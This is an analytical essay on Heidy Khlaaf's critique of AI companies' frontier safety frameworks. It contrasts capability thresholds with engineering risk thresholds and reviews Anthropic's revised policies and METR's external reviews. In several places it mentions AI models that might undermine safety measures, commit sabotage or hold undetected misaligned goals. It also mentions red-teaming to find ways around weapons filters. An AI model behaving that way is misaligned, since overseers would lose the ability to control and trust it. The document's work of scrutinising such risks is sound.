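# Heidy Khlaaf's critique of AI companies' safety frameworks

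## What is a frontier safety framework, and how do regulated industries accept risk?

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research organization. She is a prominent critic of frontier safety frameworks, the policies that set out how AI companies will test their most capable models and which protections they will apply as those models become more dangerous. She argues that the companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. To assess this criticism, readers need some knowledge of how the frameworks work and how industries such as nuclear power and aviation decide that a dangerous machine is safe enough to run.

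Khlaaf holds a doctorate from University College London in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification. In 2018 she was a research consultant at Adelard, a consultancy that evaluates safety-critical systems, according to the programme note for her talk *Standards We Love (for assuring and verifying safety-critical systems)*. Adelard had helped develop IEC 61508, a widely used standard for the safety of electronic and software-based systems. The AI Now Institute's staff page *Heidy Khlaaf* credits her with leading safety audits of systems ranging from drones to large nuclear plants. She then worked at OpenAI, where she led the safety evaluation of Codex, an early code-writing model. After that she was an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits. She worked in the practice that the firm announced, along with a paper of hers,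 in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023). In November 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Press* page still listed her as chief AI scientist.

### How the frameworks work

In a frontier safety framework, an AI company identifies an ability that would be dangerous in a model, such as helping people build biological weapons. It then sets a capability threshold, which is the level of that ability at which its existing protections would no longer be enough. Staff run capability evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, typically during training and again before release. If the results reach the threshold, the company must strengthen its protections under the framework before it continues. If it cannot, it is supposed to hold the model back or stop developing it.

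The idea comes from METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals until late 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could get such help and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without any of the developer's restrictions. If the developer could not block the help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. It would also have to stop building further models with that ability if it could not secure the weights, and wait until its security was good enough.

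METR wanted every such policy to cover the limits beyond which scaling becomes unsafe, the protections needed, the testing procedure, the response when a model passes a limit, and a way for outsiders to check that the company keeps its commitments. It also wrote that voluntary commitments alone would not contain the risk. In October 2023, after readers worried that the proposal would seem like an alternative to regulation, METR reworded the passage to make clear that it was not.

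The first company policy came from Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, which put its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared. Its announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.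 It committed to pausing training whenever a model's abilities were about to exceed what the security measures for its level could handle. It left ASL-4 undefined for the time being, and conceded that the biosafety comparison was weaker for the higher ASLs because they deal with systems that nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens.

OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta version. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For example, a model rated high if it would let someone who had taken an introductory biology course create a biological threat. Staff were to score each model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with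 safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. OpenAI called its estimates of where the levels lay speculative.

Google DeepMind's version dates from 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) explains that the company starts with a severe harm and works backwards to the minimal ability a model would need to play a part in causing it. The company calls that point a Critical Capability Level. "Early warning evaluations" are meant to give notice before a model reaches that level. When they do, the company applies a plan of security and deployment measures that takes into account the balance of benefits and risks.

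The names have since changed slightly. OpenAI's second version keeps only High and Critical, which it now calls capability thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) updated its post on the framework in April 2026 to add Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The design has spread beyond these companies. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve companies with published policies, nine of which use capability thresholds.

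### How a safety-critical industry accepts risk

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment in an undesirable or harmful way. In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead the system to cause harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, illustrates the difference with water on a staircase. The water is the hazard, and the risk depends on how likely someone is to slip and how badly they would be hurt.

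Engineers can't assess a system's risks until they know what it is for and where it will run. Developers of self-driving cars define this as an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements. Khlaaf points out that no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle.

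With the use settled, the engineers list the hazards, including those that arise when the system does exactly what its designers wanted. They rate each by probability and severity, often multiplying the two into a single index. Then they compare the result with a risk threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, define this as the level of exposure above which somebody must act and below which the risk may be accepted. It follows from a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or an individual will bear. (Myers West is co-executive director of AI Now.)

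Setting a risk threshold is a political matter as well as a technical one, as British nuclear power shows. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had chaired the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that the regulator publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could debate them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988. It invited comments and published them, a second inquiry examined the document, and a revised edition came out in 1992. The document sorts industrial risks into three groups: those so great that the regulator must refuse them, those so small that no further precaution is necessary, and those in between, which must be reduced to the lowest practicable level. HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk, which people live with for some benefit while expecting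 others to keep it under review, from an acceptable one, which they are prepared to take more or less as it is. HSE wrote that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk and not to experts alone.

In the middle band, the remaining risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a measure can be compulsory even when it costs more than its benefits are worth. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Most cases are less extreme, and HSE admits that it has no simple formula for deciding them. Its inspectors usually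 compare the operator's controls with recognised good practice. A stricter standard that a few firms have adopted voluntarily does not count as good practice until HSE has evaluated and recognised it. If a technology is too new to have established good practice, operators follow whatever existing practice applies and then weigh each further measure from first principles. Accidents can still happen at a plant that complies, because ALARP does not require zero risk.

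### Turning a tolerable risk into an engineering target

When a risk is too high, engineers add a safety function, such as an automatic shutdown. Its safety integrity level, or SIL, is a graded target for how rarely it may fail when needed. The risk reduction factor is how many times rarer the function makes the dangerous event. Khlaaf and Myers West give the bands as follows:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
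|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

An invented example shows how the target follows from the threshold. Suppose that pressure in a chemical tank will rise far enough to burst it 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years, if nothing intervenes. Suppose also that the tolerable rate for an accident this severe is 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. The engineers fit an automatic valve that releases the pressure. The valve faces a demand 0.05 times a year, and the tank bursts only if the valve fails on that occasion. If p is the probability that it fails on demand, then

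0.05 × p ≤ 0.00001, so p ≤ 0.0002.

The valve may fail at most once in 5,000 demands. That is 0.02%, which falls within SIL 3. (The band alone is not quite enough. A valve at the weak end of SIL 3, failing once in 1,000 demands, would leave the accident rate five times too high.)

The required SIL depends heavily on the tolerable rate. If the authorities accepted one burst in 10,000 years, the valve could fail once in 500 demands, and SIL 2 would be enough. If they insisted on one in a million years, the valve would need SIL 4. The engineers can estimate how often the pressure will rise, but they can't work out which of these rates is right by measuring the tank or the valve.

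To judge whether hardware meets its safety target, engineers can use measured failure rates, because parts wear out or break at random. A programming error is a fault in the design and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software safety as though failures were random. Standards such as IEC 61508, DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles instead require developers to use more rigorous techniques as the SIL rises. Engineers need further analysis to find hazards that come from the way sub-systems interact.

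They combine all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the tank, it would set out how the engineers found the hazards, the reasons for the tolerable rate, and the evidence that the failure rate is below one in 5,000. In many industries, a regulator or certifier then uses the safety case to decide whether to approve the system. When HSE wrote its tolerability document, it was itself the licensing authority for British nuclear sites (the Office for Nuclear Regulation has since taken over), so operators made the case and HSE decided whether to accept the risk. Unless a minister directed it in a specific matter, it could grant or refuse a licence without interference from government departments or the power industry.

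### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The thresholds in the AI companies' frameworks measure model capabilities rather than risk. OpenAI called its 2023 levels "risk" levels but defined each one by something the model could do, such as developing an attack on well-defended software without human help. Anthropic specified the scale of harm it had in mind, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) didn't set a tolerable probability for harm of that size.

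Capability tests can still be useful in a risk assessment, and Khlaaf has used them that way herself. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) first tested what Codex could do, because the hazards of such models were poorly understood. They found, for example, that it struggled when a task involved relationships among four or more variables. They then used the results in a hazard analysis, which rated hazards by probability and severity.

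A capability threshold marks what a model can do, while a risk threshold sets how much expected harm is acceptable. If a model can help novices make a pathogen, getting from a capability threshold to a risk threshold would require estimating how many people would try, how often the safeguards would fail to stop them, how many would succeed only because of the model, and how many people would die as a result. Someone would also have to decide how many such deaths a year are tolerable, and justify their authority to make that decision.

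## Why does Khlaaf say the frameworks do not establish safety?

Khlaaf makes her argument mainly in two papers. She published the first in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its policy, so it criticises how AI researchers in general use the language of safety engineering. Two years later, she and Myers West applied the criticism to the frameworks in a paper mostly about military AI. The argument begins with what "safety" means and ends with who may decide that a risk is acceptable.

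### Alignment and safety

Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean alignment, or trying to make AI systems pursue goals that fit human values. Khlaaf considers alignment a system requirement, which in engineering is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy the people who want it. She uses "safety" to mean preventing harm, which a system can cause even when it meets that requirement. In her example of a self-driving system, engineers write a requirement for how it drives and a separate safety requirement to prevent collisions.

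Khlaaf argues that treating alignment as safety can lead developers to skip a separate risk assessment. They still need one even if they specify values that rule out harm, because safety-critical systems with well-meant specifications turn out to have hazards too.

The distinction is sound, but on its own it is a weak objection to the frameworks, which deal largely with misuse. A model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is doing what its user asked, and Khlaaf's definition of safety covers the resulting harm. It also covers harm from a model that defies its developers, since she includes failures that arise in trying to meet an intent.

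Khlaaf and Myers West extend the objection from alignment to capabilities. They agree that people may misuse a new technology, and cite nuclear proliferation and cybercrime as precedents. They also accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations. But they argue that a general potential for misuse is not a hazard of a particular system in a particular setting, so testing for that potential can't show that any such system is safe to use.

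Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for the way AI companies and some AI safety organisations replace established methods and terms with ill-defined alternatives. One danger is that the officials who approve a system will see the words "safety case" and assume that the developer has met the standards that normally go with them. Another is that people will take safety less seriously. In a speech in February 2025, JD Vance, the US vice president, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and called for building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that safety engineering developed to make such plants reliable.

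### Assessing a stated use

Khlaaf wants AI to be assessed the way aviation authorities assess aircraft, one design at a time. A general-purpose model has so many applications, each with its own risks, that nobody can assess its safety in the abstract.

To remedy this, she borrows the concept of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. She describes an AI system's domain under five headings: the application, the people involved (including those whose data the system uses), the "vector" or part of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. For a given application, assessors work through all the headings and look for hazards that arise from combinations of them. They rate each hazard, propose mitigations and rate it again, repeating this until no undesirable risk is left. The developer of a general-purpose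 model would have to do this separately for every intended use.

She gives one full entry, for a neural network that classifies images of skin as cancerous or not:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the hazard | System design, during model training |
| Hazard | The training data do not properly represent some groups |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
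| People involved | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Possible effect | The classifier misses a cancer or labels it benign |
| Risk index | 2B |

The 2 stands for "critical", the second most severe of four categories. It covers discrimination that may lead to physical harm and errors with serious consequences for many people. The B stands for "probable", the second highest of five frequencies. The scale runs from 1A, a frequent catastrophe, to 4E, an improbable minor harm.

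The entry shows what a context-specific assessment can add. A classifier could score well on average while failing patients whom its training data left out, and an assessor who had to fill in the "protected characteristic" field would be more likely to notice. The ratings also depend heavily on judgement. A missed skin cancer can kill, and Khlaaf's scale puts death in category 1. She gives no data for "probable" either, though the entry illustrates a template and does not report an audit.

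Khlaaf had already tried a version of this method on a real product, in the 2022 hazard analysis of Codex that she wrote with OpenAI staff. They adapted MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, and wrote new severity categories for the harms a language model can cause. In 2023 she judged that the analysis's sources of hazards, such as the application or the system design, were too general to lead an assessor to specific hazards, and that it was unclear how anyone would repeat the analysis across the many uses of a general-purpose model. She meant the five headings to fix these problems.

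Khlaaf's method only partly suits general-purpose models. Her list has 17 application areas and 19 protected characteristics, which makes 323 pairs before an assessor considers users, vectors or assets. A hospital that buys a model for one purpose can ignore most of these pairs, but a company that releases a chatbot to everyone can't. The method is also hard to apply to the harms that the frameworks were written for, such as a terrorist getting help with a pathogen, because no developer would include that use in an operational design domain. Khlaaf wants assessors to consider how a system might leave its domain, and they could treat misuse as one way this happens, but she doesn't work through such a case.

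### The missing probabilities

Khlaaf concedes that estimating the probability that an AI system will fail is an open problem. For ordinary software, engineers use strict development methods in place of measured failure rates. Those methods assume that a program's design determines what it does, but in machine learning, the design determines how a model learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf adds that many of the usual ways to build confidence in software, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not apply to these models, and that researchers are still developing equivalents.

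The concession complicates the later paper, in which Khlaaf and Myers West fault the companies for making claims without quantitative thresholds. Even if a company announced a tolerable rate of harm, it could have no way to show that its model met it. In safety engineering, that would be a reason to withhold approval. Khlaaf and Myers West accept this consequence, at least for defence, where they write that under long-established principles, many AI systems would be deemed unsafe and insecure for military use. The concession means that nobody, Khlaaf included, has shown how a general-purpose model could meet her standard, but it doesn't excuse the companies from it.

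### Who may accept a risk

Khlaaf and Myers West take their account of risk acceptance from Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr helped found probabilistic risk analysis, the practice of estimating how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. He separated estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. He held that in a democracy, the expert's job ends once the risk is quantified, and public attitudes and values must then enter the decision. He considered it a mark of an autocratic society for experts to make the decision as well.

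The decision depends on values because people do not judge harm by its total alone. Starr's example compares one person disabled for a year with 365 people disabled for a day each. Both add up to 365 days of disability. Under what he called an individual value system, the single long disability is worse because each successive day weighs more heavily on the person. A societal value system is based on harm to the population as a whole. Starr thought that autocracies and armies rely too heavily on the societal system to preserve themselves, while democracies use a mixture of the two.

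He also proposed limits for nuclear power, which Khlaaf and Myers West quote in a footnote. The upper bound was about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 100 deaths a year in a population of a million, roughly the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. The design target was far lower, at 10⁻⁸. The quotation equates this with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is a slip somewhere along the line:

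10⁻⁸ × 1,000,000 = 0.01.

A rate of 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. Starr described the target as about one-hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, which fits 10⁻⁸ if such hazards kill one person in a million each year. In a country of 50 million people, the upper bound would allow 5,000 deaths a year. The target would allow one death every two years at 10⁻⁸, or five a year at 10⁻⁷.

Starr was himself an expert proposing a threshold, which is consistent with his rule as long as somebody else decides whether to adopt it. The same would be true of an AI company that submitted its thresholds to a legislature for approval. Khlaaf and Myers West object to the companies estimating the risk, choosing the threshold and then acting on it themselves. When the AI Now Institute announced the paper, Khlaaf said that the push for military AI was placing life-or-death decisions in the hands of "those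 with little public accountability".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from the same spring, supports her on this point. In it, the company wrote that its safeguards should bring risk down to "acceptable levels", and that it had weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development in setting those levels. Starr had said the public should make this trade-off. Anthropic hoped that its policy might eventually offer insights for regulation, but it did not wait for regulation before putting the policy into effect.

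Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that the companies are also filling a gap, since no government or international body has agreed on tolerances for AI. They expect that reaching agreement could take years or decades, and they want new bodies where civil society, legislatures and the judiciary would deliberate on questions such as how many deaths are acceptable and whose safety counts. In the meantime, they would keep applying existing military standards to military systems, but a chatbot on general release has no such standards.

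They reject the shortcut of accepting an AI system once it performs as well as an average human. They argue that AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do, so a comparison of average performance is a poor guide to the hazards. This is a good reason to analyse the failures separately, but a weaker one for excluding human performance as a threshold, because on Starr's account the public decides what to tolerate, and it might well accept a machine that harms fewer people than the humans it replaces.

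### Her reading of the company frameworks

Khlaaf and Myers West's most detailed criticism is of how Google DeepMind used the term "safety case". They quote a passage in which the company sets "a robustness target" for its safeguards based on a safety case, which they consider backwards. In the tank example, the valve's target came from the tolerable accident rate, before anyone argued that the valve met it. If developers use the safety case to set the target, the people arguing that a system is good enough also choose how good it has to be.

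They also object that Google DeepMind treats the safety case as a mitigation. The original version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, divided protections into security mitigations, which keep model weights from leaking, and deployment mitigations, which limit access to dangerous abilities, with several levels of each. A safety case is the argument that these mitigations are sufficient, and does not itself limit anything.

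The criticism is fair to the wording they quote, but the gap is narrower than they suggest. They themselves write that a safety case must show that its targets are well-founded, so some reasoning about targets belongs in it. Google DeepMind had also adopted wording much closer to the ordinary meaning before their paper appeared. In its February update, Google DeepMind (2025) described a safety case as "an assessable argument" that it would develop while it refined its safeguards.

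Khlaaf and Myers West criticize a sentence in Anthropic's 2023 policy about an "affirmative case" that its models will not autonomously try to undermine its safety measures or "cause large-scale catastrophe". They say that the company neither attached numbers to the claim nor explained what "catastrophe", "undermine" and "autonomously" meant. The objection is partly mistaken, because Anthropic did define catastrophe in that policy, by the scale of deaths or damage, and said that it used the term in that sense throughout. But it gave no probability and no comparable definition of undermining its safety measures. An engineer would need a claim like "the chance of this event, in this deployment, is below one in 100,000 a year" before deciding what evidence could support it.

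They also leave out where the sentence comes from. Anthropic put it in a "possible sketch" of the measures for the still undefined ASL-4, and wrote that it did not know which measures would be right. By the time of their paper, Anthropic had replaced that version twice, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version then in force, Anthropic would have to make an affirmative case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case would have to identify the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels, with evidence about the model's capabilities, its alignment and the safeguards. This is more specific than the sentence they quote, and it looks more like a safety case. But Anthropic put no number on "acceptable" in its table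 of thresholds and safeguards, so the main objection still applies.

### Red-teaming and independent scrutiny

In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which they then train it to avoid. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" is a better name, since testers look for unusual inputs that make the system fail. Khlaaf and Myers West add that testers can't tell which outputs would be hazardous without a stated use for the model. They also say that the safeguards built on such tests have repeatedly proved brittle.

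They want safety cases to rest on established techniques instead, and they name three. In hazard and operability studies, a team asks what would follow from each possible deviation from the design. Fault tree analysis traces an accident back to combinations of failures, and failure modes and effects analysis works forward from the failure of each part. In the earlier paper, however, Khlaaf called the last two unsuitable for AI-based systems because they assume that parts fail at random. The positions are compatible if engineers use these techniques only on the conventional parts of a larger system, but the model would then need a different method, and stress testing is one of the few candidates.

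Red-teaming can't easily establish a failure rate. Suppose testers make 3,000 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. If real attackers' attempts were a random draw from the same pool, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. But real attackers look for what the testers missed, and once one of them finds it, others can copy it.

Anthropic's 2023 policy gave red-teaming a large role. The company would release an ASL-3 model only if leading experts spent at least "many dozens of hours" per topic trying to extract seriously dangerous help from it and failed. Red-teaming did not entirely replace hazard analysis. Anthropic also planned to work out who might attempt which kind of attack, how, and with what likelihood and consequences, and it was considering controlled experiments comparing people with and without access to the model.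 It had not published its first work of this kind, so outsiders could not judge it.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, without enforceable thresholds, companies that stand to gain from deployment set arbitrary tolerances and judge their own products against them. Commercial secrecy keeps the assessments from outsiders, and military classification hides how the products are used. Anthropic's original policy fits this description fairly well. A staff member reported to the board each quarter on how the company was carrying out the policy, and the board approved changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of Anthropic's governing bodies. The policy mentioned external audits only in its sketch for ASL-4.

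Neither paper discusses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by name. The 2023 paper predates it by nine months, and the 2025 paper draws its examples from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Much of the argument would apply to OpenAI's framework, since OpenAI also defined its levels by what a model could do and decided for itself which levels were acceptable, but this is an inference from Khlaaf's general position.

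### Nuclear comparisons and military uses

Khlaaf has made parts of the argument to a wider audience. In October 2023 she wrote an article for TIME, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*. Khlaaf and Myers West cite it when they accuse AI developers of comparing the dangers of AI to those of the nuclear age while discarding the thresholds that age produced. In November 2026 she was one of ten experts in a WIRED feature, *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot*. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she separated real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to the existing field of risk assessment.

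Khlaaf's charge of inconsistency is persuasive whether or not AI is as dangerous as the companies say. If it is, the case for nuclear-style thresholds is obvious. If it is less dangerous, the companies lose their justification for building their frameworks around catastrophe and giving less attention to ordinary failures in use.

Those ordinary failures are the main subject of the 2025 paper. Military engineers verify that a system meets its safety specification, and validate that it serves its purpose in the field without unacceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that capability evaluations will displace both checks. They criticise Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group assigned to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models, for taking a capabilities approach. They also warn that lower military standards could spread to civilian infrastructure, because each set of standards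 influences the other.

Their examples come from the war in Gaza. Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, although such models were less accurate in Arabic. The forces also used an algorithm that estimated from cell-tower data how many civilians were in an area. It did not account for phones that were off or out of power, or for children without phones. A general benchmark could not have revealed this hazard, which depended on who in Gaza was carrying a working phone.

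## Do the current frameworks still set their own thresholds and check themselves?

Khlaaf and Myers West wrote their critique in spring 2025. Since then, Anthropic has replaced the policy they criticised, and California and the European Union have begun to regulate how companies write such policies. Readers can check three of their claims against the newer documents: that companies choose their own thresholds, that no independent body verifies their safety claims, and that nobody with public authority has accepted the risk.

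### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

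For each capability threshold, the policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends to the whole industry. The recommendations can be much more demanding. For models that could automate the work of a top research team, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong case that not even malicious insiders could use them to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require controls that bind the chief executive too. For itself, Anthropic promises research into better security, detailed logs of its AI development, alignment tests, stronger red-teaming, and reports that at least one outside expert will review. It adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

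Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay cover "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research, and depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic will match them or delay. But neither commitment applies if a close competitor has weak protections, which is the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

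Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, does contain numbers, but they measure capability. Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have to do with automation. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, so

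3 × 3 = 9, and two such years give 9 × 9 = 81.

An 81-fold gain in a single year would mean that progress had doubled in speed. Nobody can derive a probability of catastrophe from that figure. The definition of catastrophe has also become less precise, because Anthropic has dropped the death toll and dollar figure it gave in 2023. It now uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats as an example, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents.

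The new Risk Reports come closer to what Khlaaf wants. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured like a safety case. Its section on misaligned models sets out a threat model, eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. But the claims are expressed in words rather than probabilities. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely", and another is that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An engineer would need probabilities to compare the result with a tolerable rate. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, and the section includes that review.

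### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other companies' models already pose. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

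Anthropic has used that power often, publishing five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. On 10 February, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold. The new version also added a threshold for AI systems with enough access and trust to commit serious sabotage, which could apply to weaker models, so the change was not simply a loosening. Anthropic had already published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. Still, it could drop a threshold its models were approaching without asking anyone outside the company.

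Other revisions made the frameworks stricter in some ways and looser in others. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to include damage comparable to that of COVID-19, where the old wording covered only damage "far beyond" it. But a model now reaches the threshold only if it can substitute for scarce world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to give significant help.

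Anthropic also grades its own progress towards the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such workarounds. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The outsiders' results are a better benchmark than an internal opinion, but comparing two groups of testers does not show how often a real attacker would succeed.

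Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. People inside Anthropic's governance structure judge whether both conditions hold. The rules for these reviews are fairly strong. The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewers can publish their criticism if they leave out confidential details, but they can't block a release. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review, but the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether the results were safe.

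### METR's check on the August report

METR has gone further than these minimum rules require. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, and said it expected changes to the public version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

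METR had much better access when it assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models between 12 August and 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it also saw staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and wasn't given the chance.

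Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the model of task difficulty, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

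This matters for the framework because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of its research. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

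METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. The disagreement also shows how much discretion a capability threshold can leave, because when reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, whoever interprets them largely decides whether a threshold of 2 has been crossed.

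The public can check only part of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and say which findings relied on the redacted evidence. It warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

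On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether compulsory external review has begun, since that depends on Anthropic concluding that a particular model has met the threshold.

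### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

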